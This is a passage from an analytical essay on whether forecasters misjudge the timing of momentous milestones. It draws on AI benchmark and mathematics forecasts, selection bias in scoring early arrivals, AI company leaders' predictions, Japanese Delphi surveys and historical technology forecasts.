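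A forecast can't be late by more than the time it looks ahead. LEAP panellists were forecasting the FrontierMath score in 2030, so their median could hardly be 28 years late. Probabilities give a fairer comparison. A forecaster with a median of 2054 who assumes a constant yearly chance gives about a 4% chance to the first 21 months, the period in which the Navier-Stokes proof arrived. The XPT superforecasters gave 7.2% to the MMLU result and 9.3% to the MATH result. On this measure, the exam scores surprised them nearly as much as the solution to one of the hardest problems in mathematics surprised the ESPAI respondents.

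The gap is wider if we use the XPT experts, who put the probability of these exam results between 21% and 44%. They are arguably the better comparison, because the ESPAI respondents are also AI experts. So there is still a difference between momentous and ordinary milestones, but it is much smaller than the 28-year figure makes it seem.

Difficulty is harder to control for. The Riemann hypothesis is famous largely because mathematicians have failed to prove it for more than 150 years, so its importance is hard to separate from its difficulty. Suppose AI's ability doubles every year, but a forecaster thinks it doubles every two years. She will expect a task that needs four times today's ability to take four years, and it will take two. She will expect a task that needs about a thousand times today's ability to take twenty years, and it will take ten. Her forecast is two years too late for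 the easy task and ten years too late for the hard one, even though she never considered the stakes.

This is much like exponential growth bias, and Todd says he made this kind of mistake. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. For the unsolved problems, he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. These are all opinions about AI's abilities rather than about what would happen afterwards.

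Some people responded to the Riemann proof by suggesting that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström calls this an attempt to avoid the conclusion that powerful AI is near, and quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who replied that finding much better AI algorithms might also be easier than expected. But the suggestion matters for the question of stakes, because forecasters who misjudged the problem's difficulty would have predicted too late a date even with a perfect understanding of AI.

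Forecasters may not have seen the stakes as high. A proof about prime numbers changes little in most people's lives, but some found the idea of an AI that could produce one alarming. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet such an AI, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. A forecaster who agreed with Sutherland might have predicted a later date because of what such an AI would imply, but one who thought of the hypothesis as a very hard puzzle had no such reason.

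### The early arrivals get scored first

The table also has a selection bias. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, points out that when an event could happen at any time, we can score a forecast of it as soon as it happens but have to wait if it doesn't. Early arrivals are therefore overrepresented among the events scored so far, which makes sound forecasts look too late.

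Even a perfect forecaster would seem very inaccurate if she were scored only on the problems that had already been solved. If each of 100 unsolved math problems has a 2% chance of being solved in any year, her correct median forecast for each is 34 years away. After two years, mathematicians will have solved about four of them, each more than 32 years earlier than her median.

Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew their true probabilities. The forecaster still appeared to underestimate those probabilities until every deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions, only 35 of which had resolved early, with their deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 made events seem 1.47 percentage points more frequent for any given forecast.

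The Riemann and Navier-Stokes rows have this problem because they are in the table only because somebody found the proofs. P versus NP and AGI are missing because those questions are still open. The XPT's olympiad result may have the same problem, since participants forecast the year of the first gold medal, and the question would presumably still be open if AI had failed in 2025. Benchmark questions with a set date don't have it, because the organisers can score them whatever happens.

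Lehmann's remedy is to use only questions whose deadlines have passed. For example, the Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa asked whether AI would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of June 2025. The community forecast was 1%, and the answer was no. Forecasters got this momentous milestone right, but a list of surprises would leave it out. The XPT has a question for 2030 on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, and it will be a good test because the answer will be counted whether it is yes or no.

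This kind of selection can explain one early proof more easily than it can explain all the results of autumn 2026. Häggström recounts that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. If forecasters had been right about how fast AI was improving, a few problems should still have been solved early by luck. Hundreds of solutions at once suggest that forecasters underestimated the pace, though the results aren't independent, because one unexpected leap in AI's mathematical ability could have produced them all.

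Forecasts on other subjects offer a larger sample. *The knowability of the future* analysed about a million resolved prediction-market contracts in twelve domains and found that events happened about as often as the prices implied. The EconoTimes report *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts may therefore be more prone to error on important subjects, but apparently not always in the same direction. This is slight evidence against a general tendency to predict that big events will happen later than they do.

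### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies expect great things from AI and have tended to give the earliest dates. Todd finds them only a little too optimistic. He thinks someone would have done quite well by assuming that whatever these leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months.

How small the leaders' error is depends on whether the delay stays fixed or grows with the length of the forecast. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. If leaders are at most a year too early, such AI would arrive by the end of 2028. If it takes up to three times as long as they predict, it could arrive as late as 2034.

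A few of their predictions have already come due.

- At the beginning of 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. AI solved one after about twenty months, though it was OpenAI's.
- In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. It didn't.
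- AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks as missed a prediction by Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and one by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. This website names no author and deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its overall score, one hit out of five, probably makes public forecasters look worse than they are.

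The leaders therefore predicted dates that were too early for some of the largest claims and roughly right for the mathematics, while most other forecasters predicted dates that were too late. The leaders' pattern is the opposite of what psychological distance predicts for people who expect enormous change. Hope could explain it, but so could inside knowledge, and the leaders also have financial reasons to name early dates in public.

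### The worried forecasters

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is the best-known forecast from people who fear that AI could be catastrophic. If fear had made them expect AI far too early, the error should be visible by now.

Todd cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, that events have so far moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, something the scenario places 24 months after its publication would take between 27 and 34 months. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he looked at.

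The authors also presented the scenario as the most likely course of events, and their median dates were later. Their actual forecasts could therefore still have been about right with progress 10% to 30% slower than in the scenario.

This is limited evidence against a large severity effect in their case. Progress was faster than nearly everyone expected, which makes early forecasts look good whatever the reasons behind them. We also can't yet score the scenario's most extreme events, in which AI takes over AI research and then surpasses humans at everything, and those are the events where fear would affect forecasts most.

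In 2025 the authors pushed their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again, most recently in November. They were presumably no less afraid of AI when they pushed the dates later, so something other than fear drove the changes. Fear could still have made every date a year or two too early, because a constant error wouldn't show up in the revisions.

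## Scored forecasts of earlier technologies

The AI forecasts scored so far cover only a few years and a single technology that sped up unexpectedly. Forecasts of earlier technologies cover decades and many fields, and some of the forecasters also rated how important or desirable each technology would be. We can therefore check whether technologies rated more important got later dates than the rest, and whether those dates were less accurate.

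### How to score an old forecast

To score a forecast, a judge needs a clear claim, a date and a way to find out what happened. The judge also needs a rule for interpreting vague wording, preferably chosen before looking at the outcomes. For example, "Computers will transform the office by 2000" could be right or wrong depending on what counts as transforming an office.

Famous quotations are poor evidence even when they meet these conditions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. People retell this remark because it was so wrong, but not the equally pessimistic remarks of inventors whose machines never left the ground. A collection of such quotations therefore makes experts look far too pessimistic.

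Scoring every item on a list avoids this problem. But if each item is a prediction that something will happen by 2000, a low hit rate shows that many predictions were too early, and no result can show that any were too late. A technology that arrives 25 years before the deadline counts as a success, and one that the forecaster never thought of isn't on the list.

### Lists of predictions

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (roughly, "what were they thinking?"). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts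 from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% met this standard.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of such estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances of about 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the 100 innovations on their main list a chance above 83%, and so were hugely overconfident. However, they denied that the book was an attempt to predict the future.

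The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Business computers may seem ordinary now only because they succeeded, so this contrast doesn't show that the radical ideas failed. A fair comparison would need ratings of how radical each idea seemed in 1967, but Albright grouped the predictions by technological field. He recommends looking for sustained trends in underlying technologies, where falling costs let more people contribute.

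*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is a little more relevant to the question of stakes. It compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened, and fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Predictions of change were about as accurate as predictions of no change. If people generally underrated radical change, we would expect predictions of no change to have failed more often. Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is another reason to be wary of AI milestones defined by their consequences.

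Individual futurists can do much worse. The blogger Luu gives Ray Kurzweil, who expects exponential progress to bring enormous benefits, a score of 7%. The causes Luu lists include generous readings of the data and a tendency to treat technology as a panacea. Kurzweil also assumes that exponential trends must continue, which would lead even someone who dreaded the result to predict early dates, so his errors may not be due to wishful thinking alone.

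### Importance and forecast dates

The best direct evidence comes from Delphi surveys, in which experts anonymously answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Large Delphi surveys have about 2,000 participants on average and up to about 450 questions, according to *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022).

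Japan has run such a survey roughly every five years since 1971. Respondents say when they expect each of several hundred developments, called topics, and the median answer becomes the forecast date. They also rate each topic's importance. The organisers average these ratings into an index, counting "high" as 100, "medium" as 50, "low" as 25 and "unnecessary" as 0.

*The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), compares the forecast dates of 1,072 topics grouped by importance: the 100 most important, 476 of medium importance and 496 of low. The dates followed much the same pattern in all three groups. The median date for the top 100 was 2012, about 15 years ahead.

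The experts didn't appear to forecast later dates for more important developments, but importance is a poor measure of magnitude. A wall socket combining telephone, internet and television scored 83 for importance, the same as a room-temperature superconductor. The experts expected the socket in 2007 and the superconductor in 2020. The survey also looked only about thirty years ahead, so the organisers had probably left out the most radical possibilities. Important topics may also attract more funding, which would be a good reason to expect them sooner and could have hidden a bias towards expecting them later.

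Comparing the same topic across surveys comes closer to holding the event constant. The 1997 survey repeated 382 topics from 1992, some with small changes of wording. The importance index fell by at least ten points for 106 of these topics and rose by at least ten points for 10. NISTEP published the forecast dates for the five largest falls and for five of the rises.

- **Importance fell.** The dates moved back by an average of 4.4 years. For example, crops bred to resist drought and salt dropped from 92 to 61 on the index, and their date moved from 2009 to 2014.
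- **Importance rose.** The dates moved back by an average of 2.6 years. A high-capacity polymer battery went from 63 to 82, and its date moved from 2008 to 2011.

The dates slipped slightly less when importance rose, which is the opposite of what we would expect if higher stakes made events seem further away. Ten hand-picked topics can't establish much, though, and disappointing progress might have pushed back some topics' dates and also lowered their importance.

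### Which topics came true

In 1996 specialist committees judged whether the topics from 1971 and 1976 had been realized. They called a topic "partially realized" if only some of it had happened, or if its wording was too vague for a definite answer. The experts look accurate or much too optimistic depending largely on how we count the partially realized topics.

Suppose a topic has a constant yearly chance of being realised and a median date m years after 1971. If the median is right, the chance that it happens within the 25 years to 1996 is

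1 − 0.5^(25/m)

The table applies this to the middle year of each range of dates.

| Date forecast in 1971 | Topics | Expected by 1996 if the dates were right | Realised at least partly | Fully realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1985 | 212 | 76% | 76% | 37% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 64% | 59% | 20% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 55% | 35% | 9% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 47% | 26% | 9% |

If partial successes count, the experts did well on the nearer topics but were too optimistic about the distant ones. They were too optimistic about both if only full successes count. The expected figures would change somewhat, especially in the last row, if progress builds towards a threshold, but nothing here suggests that experts predict distant technologies too late.

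NISTEP also compares outcomes by importance.

| Importance index | 1971 topics fully realised | 1971 topics realised at least partly | 1976 topics fully realised | 1976 topics realised at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 24% | 78% | 18% | 63% |
| 80–90 | 25% | 59% | 16% | 58% |
| 70–80 | 11% | 56% | 23% | 57% |
| 60–70 | 26% | 61% | 22% | 61% |
| 50–60 | 28% | 59% | 15% | 49% |
| 40–50 | 19% | 42% | 14% | 43% |
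| Under 40 | 16% | 32% | 14% | 33% |

If experts had predicted dates that were too late for important developments, those topics should have been realised by 1996 more often than unimportant ones with similar predicted dates. They were, counting partial successes. Across the two surveys, 72% of topics with importance scores over 90 were at least partly realised, compared with 33% of those scoring under 40. Only 22% and 15% were fully realised, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

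Vague wording could explain much of the difference. An ambitious topic with several parts has more ways to succeed partially than a narrow one. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute IFENG, covers the surveys from 1971 to 1992, and its results fit this explanation. The average importance index was 65.5 for fully realised topics, 67.2 for partly realised ones and 61.6 for unrealised ones, so partly realised topics ranked highest, though only slightly above fully realised ones.

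Lack of interest is another explanation. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that topics that failed because few people needed them tended to have low importance ratings from the start. If nobody wants a product enough to finish it, its failure is weak evidence of how experts react to high stakes.

### Receding dates and early arrivals

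Yokoo reports that about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. The assessors didn't compare forecast years with actual years, because it was often hard to say exactly when a topic had been realised. We therefore can't calculate how many years too early or late the forecasts were, but we can see how the forecast dates for recurring topics changed from survey to survey.

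| Survey | Preventing the spread of cancer in the body | Managing traffic across a city |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Not included | 1983 |
| 1976 | 1993 | 1996 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 1997 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 1998 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 2003 |
| 1997 | 2013 | 2007 |

Where there are two dates, two panels answered the question. The wording of the traffic topic changed over the years, but the forecast dates for both topics receded by nearly a year for each year that passed. Stopping the spread of cancer would save many lives, while better traffic control would mostly save time, yet experts kept making the same kind of mistake about both. They had little chance to learn from it because, as *Overconfident Pessimism* points out, technology forecasters may wait 5 to 30 years to find out whether they were right.

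Some radical developments did arrive early. Just before the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, the Japanese panel predicted that scientists would clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. Yokoo also lists 13 developments from the 1992 survey that arrived more than five years ahead of forecast, including direct connections between brains and computers, artificial cells, an explanation of ageing and space tourism. She suggests that experts may have assumed, without much thought, that such things would take a long time.

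That is close to what psychological distance predicts, but the evidence is weak. The assessors judged all 13 topics only partly realised, and even that was generous in 2009 for one of them, AI that imitates the brain's thought processes. Selection is also a problem, as it was for the AI milestones that arrived early. The field seems to matter more than the stakes. In the life sciences, 29 of the 46 topics forecast for after 2010 had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two had, though breakthroughs there would hardly be less important.

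### Hope and expertise on expert panels

In *Desirability bias in foresight*, Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted, and lower probabilities to ones they didn't want, than to ones they felt neutral about. These differences shrank from round to round but did not always disappear.

Hope would produce this pattern, but psychological distance and a severity effect would not. However, the participants were judging different developments, and the ones they wanted may actually have been more likely because people work towards them. Some participants may also have come to like developments they considered inevitable.

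The difference shrank, which suggests that at least some of it was a mistake, although answers in a Delphi survey tend to converge whatever caused the original disagreement. Ecken and colleagues worry most about panels whose members all want the same thing. Seeing the group's answers might moderate one person's hopes, but it won't if everyone else shares them.

*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) found that the experts who rated their own knowledge highest in a 1993 German Delphi survey and a 1998 Austrian one were also the most optimistic. Top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributes this to their personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to get an invention working and into general use.

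Tichy found that the optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for changes in how people organise their work. This is the opposite of what we would expect if excitement about radical change caused the optimism. Experts may know most about modest improvements in their own field and forget how slowly other people adopt them. However, few of the Austrian forecasts can have come due within four years, so the top experts were optimistic mainly by comparison with other respondents, and some of them may have been right.

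### Flight, chain reactions, fusion and cultured meat

Four well-known cases can't tell us how often experts are wrong, but they help in comparing stakes with difficulty as an explanation.

Insiders doubted two of the technologies shortly before they worked. Wilbur Wright said that people would not fly for fifty years, but he was discouraged after a bad season of glider tests, and he kept building. In early 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility and, when asked, put the chance at about 10%. As Leo Szilard later told the story, their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Rabi meant that a 10% chance was enough to act on, not that Fermi's estimate was wrong. When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, it can make sense to prepare for an outcome you think is unlikely. Fermi's team produced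 the first chain reaction in December 1942.

The other two technologies disappointed their supporters. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant was supplying electricity. Cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells, had its first public tasting in 2013. Companies then promised affordable products within a few years. By 2023 American diners could buy small amounts of it in restaurants.

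Perceived stakes are a poor guide to the direction of error in these forecasts. Flight and fusion both promised enormous and mostly welcome changes, but their forecasts erred in opposite directions. The stakes of chain reactions and fusion are even more alike, since both release nuclear energy that can power cities or destroy them.

Difficulty is a better explanation, if we separate a first demonstration from cheap production. The Wrights needed one aircraft that flew, and Fermi needed one working pile of uranium and graphite. Fusion power and cultured meat have to compete on price with existing products. If Wright had been talking about affordable air travel for ordinary people, his forecast of fifty years would have been fairly good.

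This explanation is easier to see in hindsight. When Bhabha predicted a fusion reactor within two decades, less than three years had passed since the first hydrogen bomb test, and physicists had gone from discovering fission to building a bomb in under seven years. His forecast may have seemed cautious, even to someone with no particular hopes for fusion.

Stakes still somewhat influenced events. Fear of a German bomb brought government money to Fermi's work, which was a sound reason to expect results sooner. Cultured meat companies had a reason to announce early dates because they needed investors, while people who thought the technology hopeless had little reason to announce any date. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this kind of selection makes public statements about AI too optimistic by less than a decade.

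### AI forecasts before 2000

In 2016, Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, found that early optimism about AI was real but less widespread than its reputation suggests. He read histories of the field and traced many predictions to their original sources. He was checking the common claim that AI researchers have always promised too much, which people cite as a reason to move today's forecasts later.

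Most of the forecasts date from 1956 to 1973. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

The mathematician I. J. Good is the most relevant forecaster here because he thought the stakes could hardly be higher. He expected machines to design better machines until they had taken over all of science and nobody needed to work. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, if anyone built one in the next century. In 1962 he predicted that the resulting explosion of progress would come in 1978, and in 1970 he estimated that a machine far more intelligent than any person would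 arrive in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Even if radical change felt remote to Good, he still gave dates only 16 to 24 years away. He may have been hopeful, but he also reasoned from rough estimates of what it would take to build such a machine.

Two of the best-known examples of hype are weaker than they look.

- **Simon's twenty years.** In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. His prediction therefore falls short of HLMI.
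- **Minsky's three to eight years.** A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. He denied having said it. The journalist also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerated what a robot at Stanford could do.

A 1972 survey better reflects ordinary opinion. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought they would take longer than 50. The median fell between 1992 and 2022. That was too early for many definitions of human-level AI, but nearly three-quarters of the respondents rejected the sort of date that Simon and Minsky famously predicted.

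Researchers also seem to have learned from the early failures. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. At its height, in 1984, senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter". A large collection of published forecasts contains only three forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

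That collection is weak evidence for claims about AI forecasters in general. Of its 65 individual forecasts, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers said nothing about when human-level machines would arrive. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have been common but had less reason to write about it.

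A few skeptics did publish their doubts. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the field's methods. Muehlhauser considers it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, but AI researchers hardly responded to it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different kind of computer, with many parts working at once, as in the brain. In 1963 he also warned of what amounts to exponential growth bias. Dreyfus and Shannon based their doubts on how the machines of the day worked, and a reader could have accepted their arguments whether she wanted intelligent machines or feared them.
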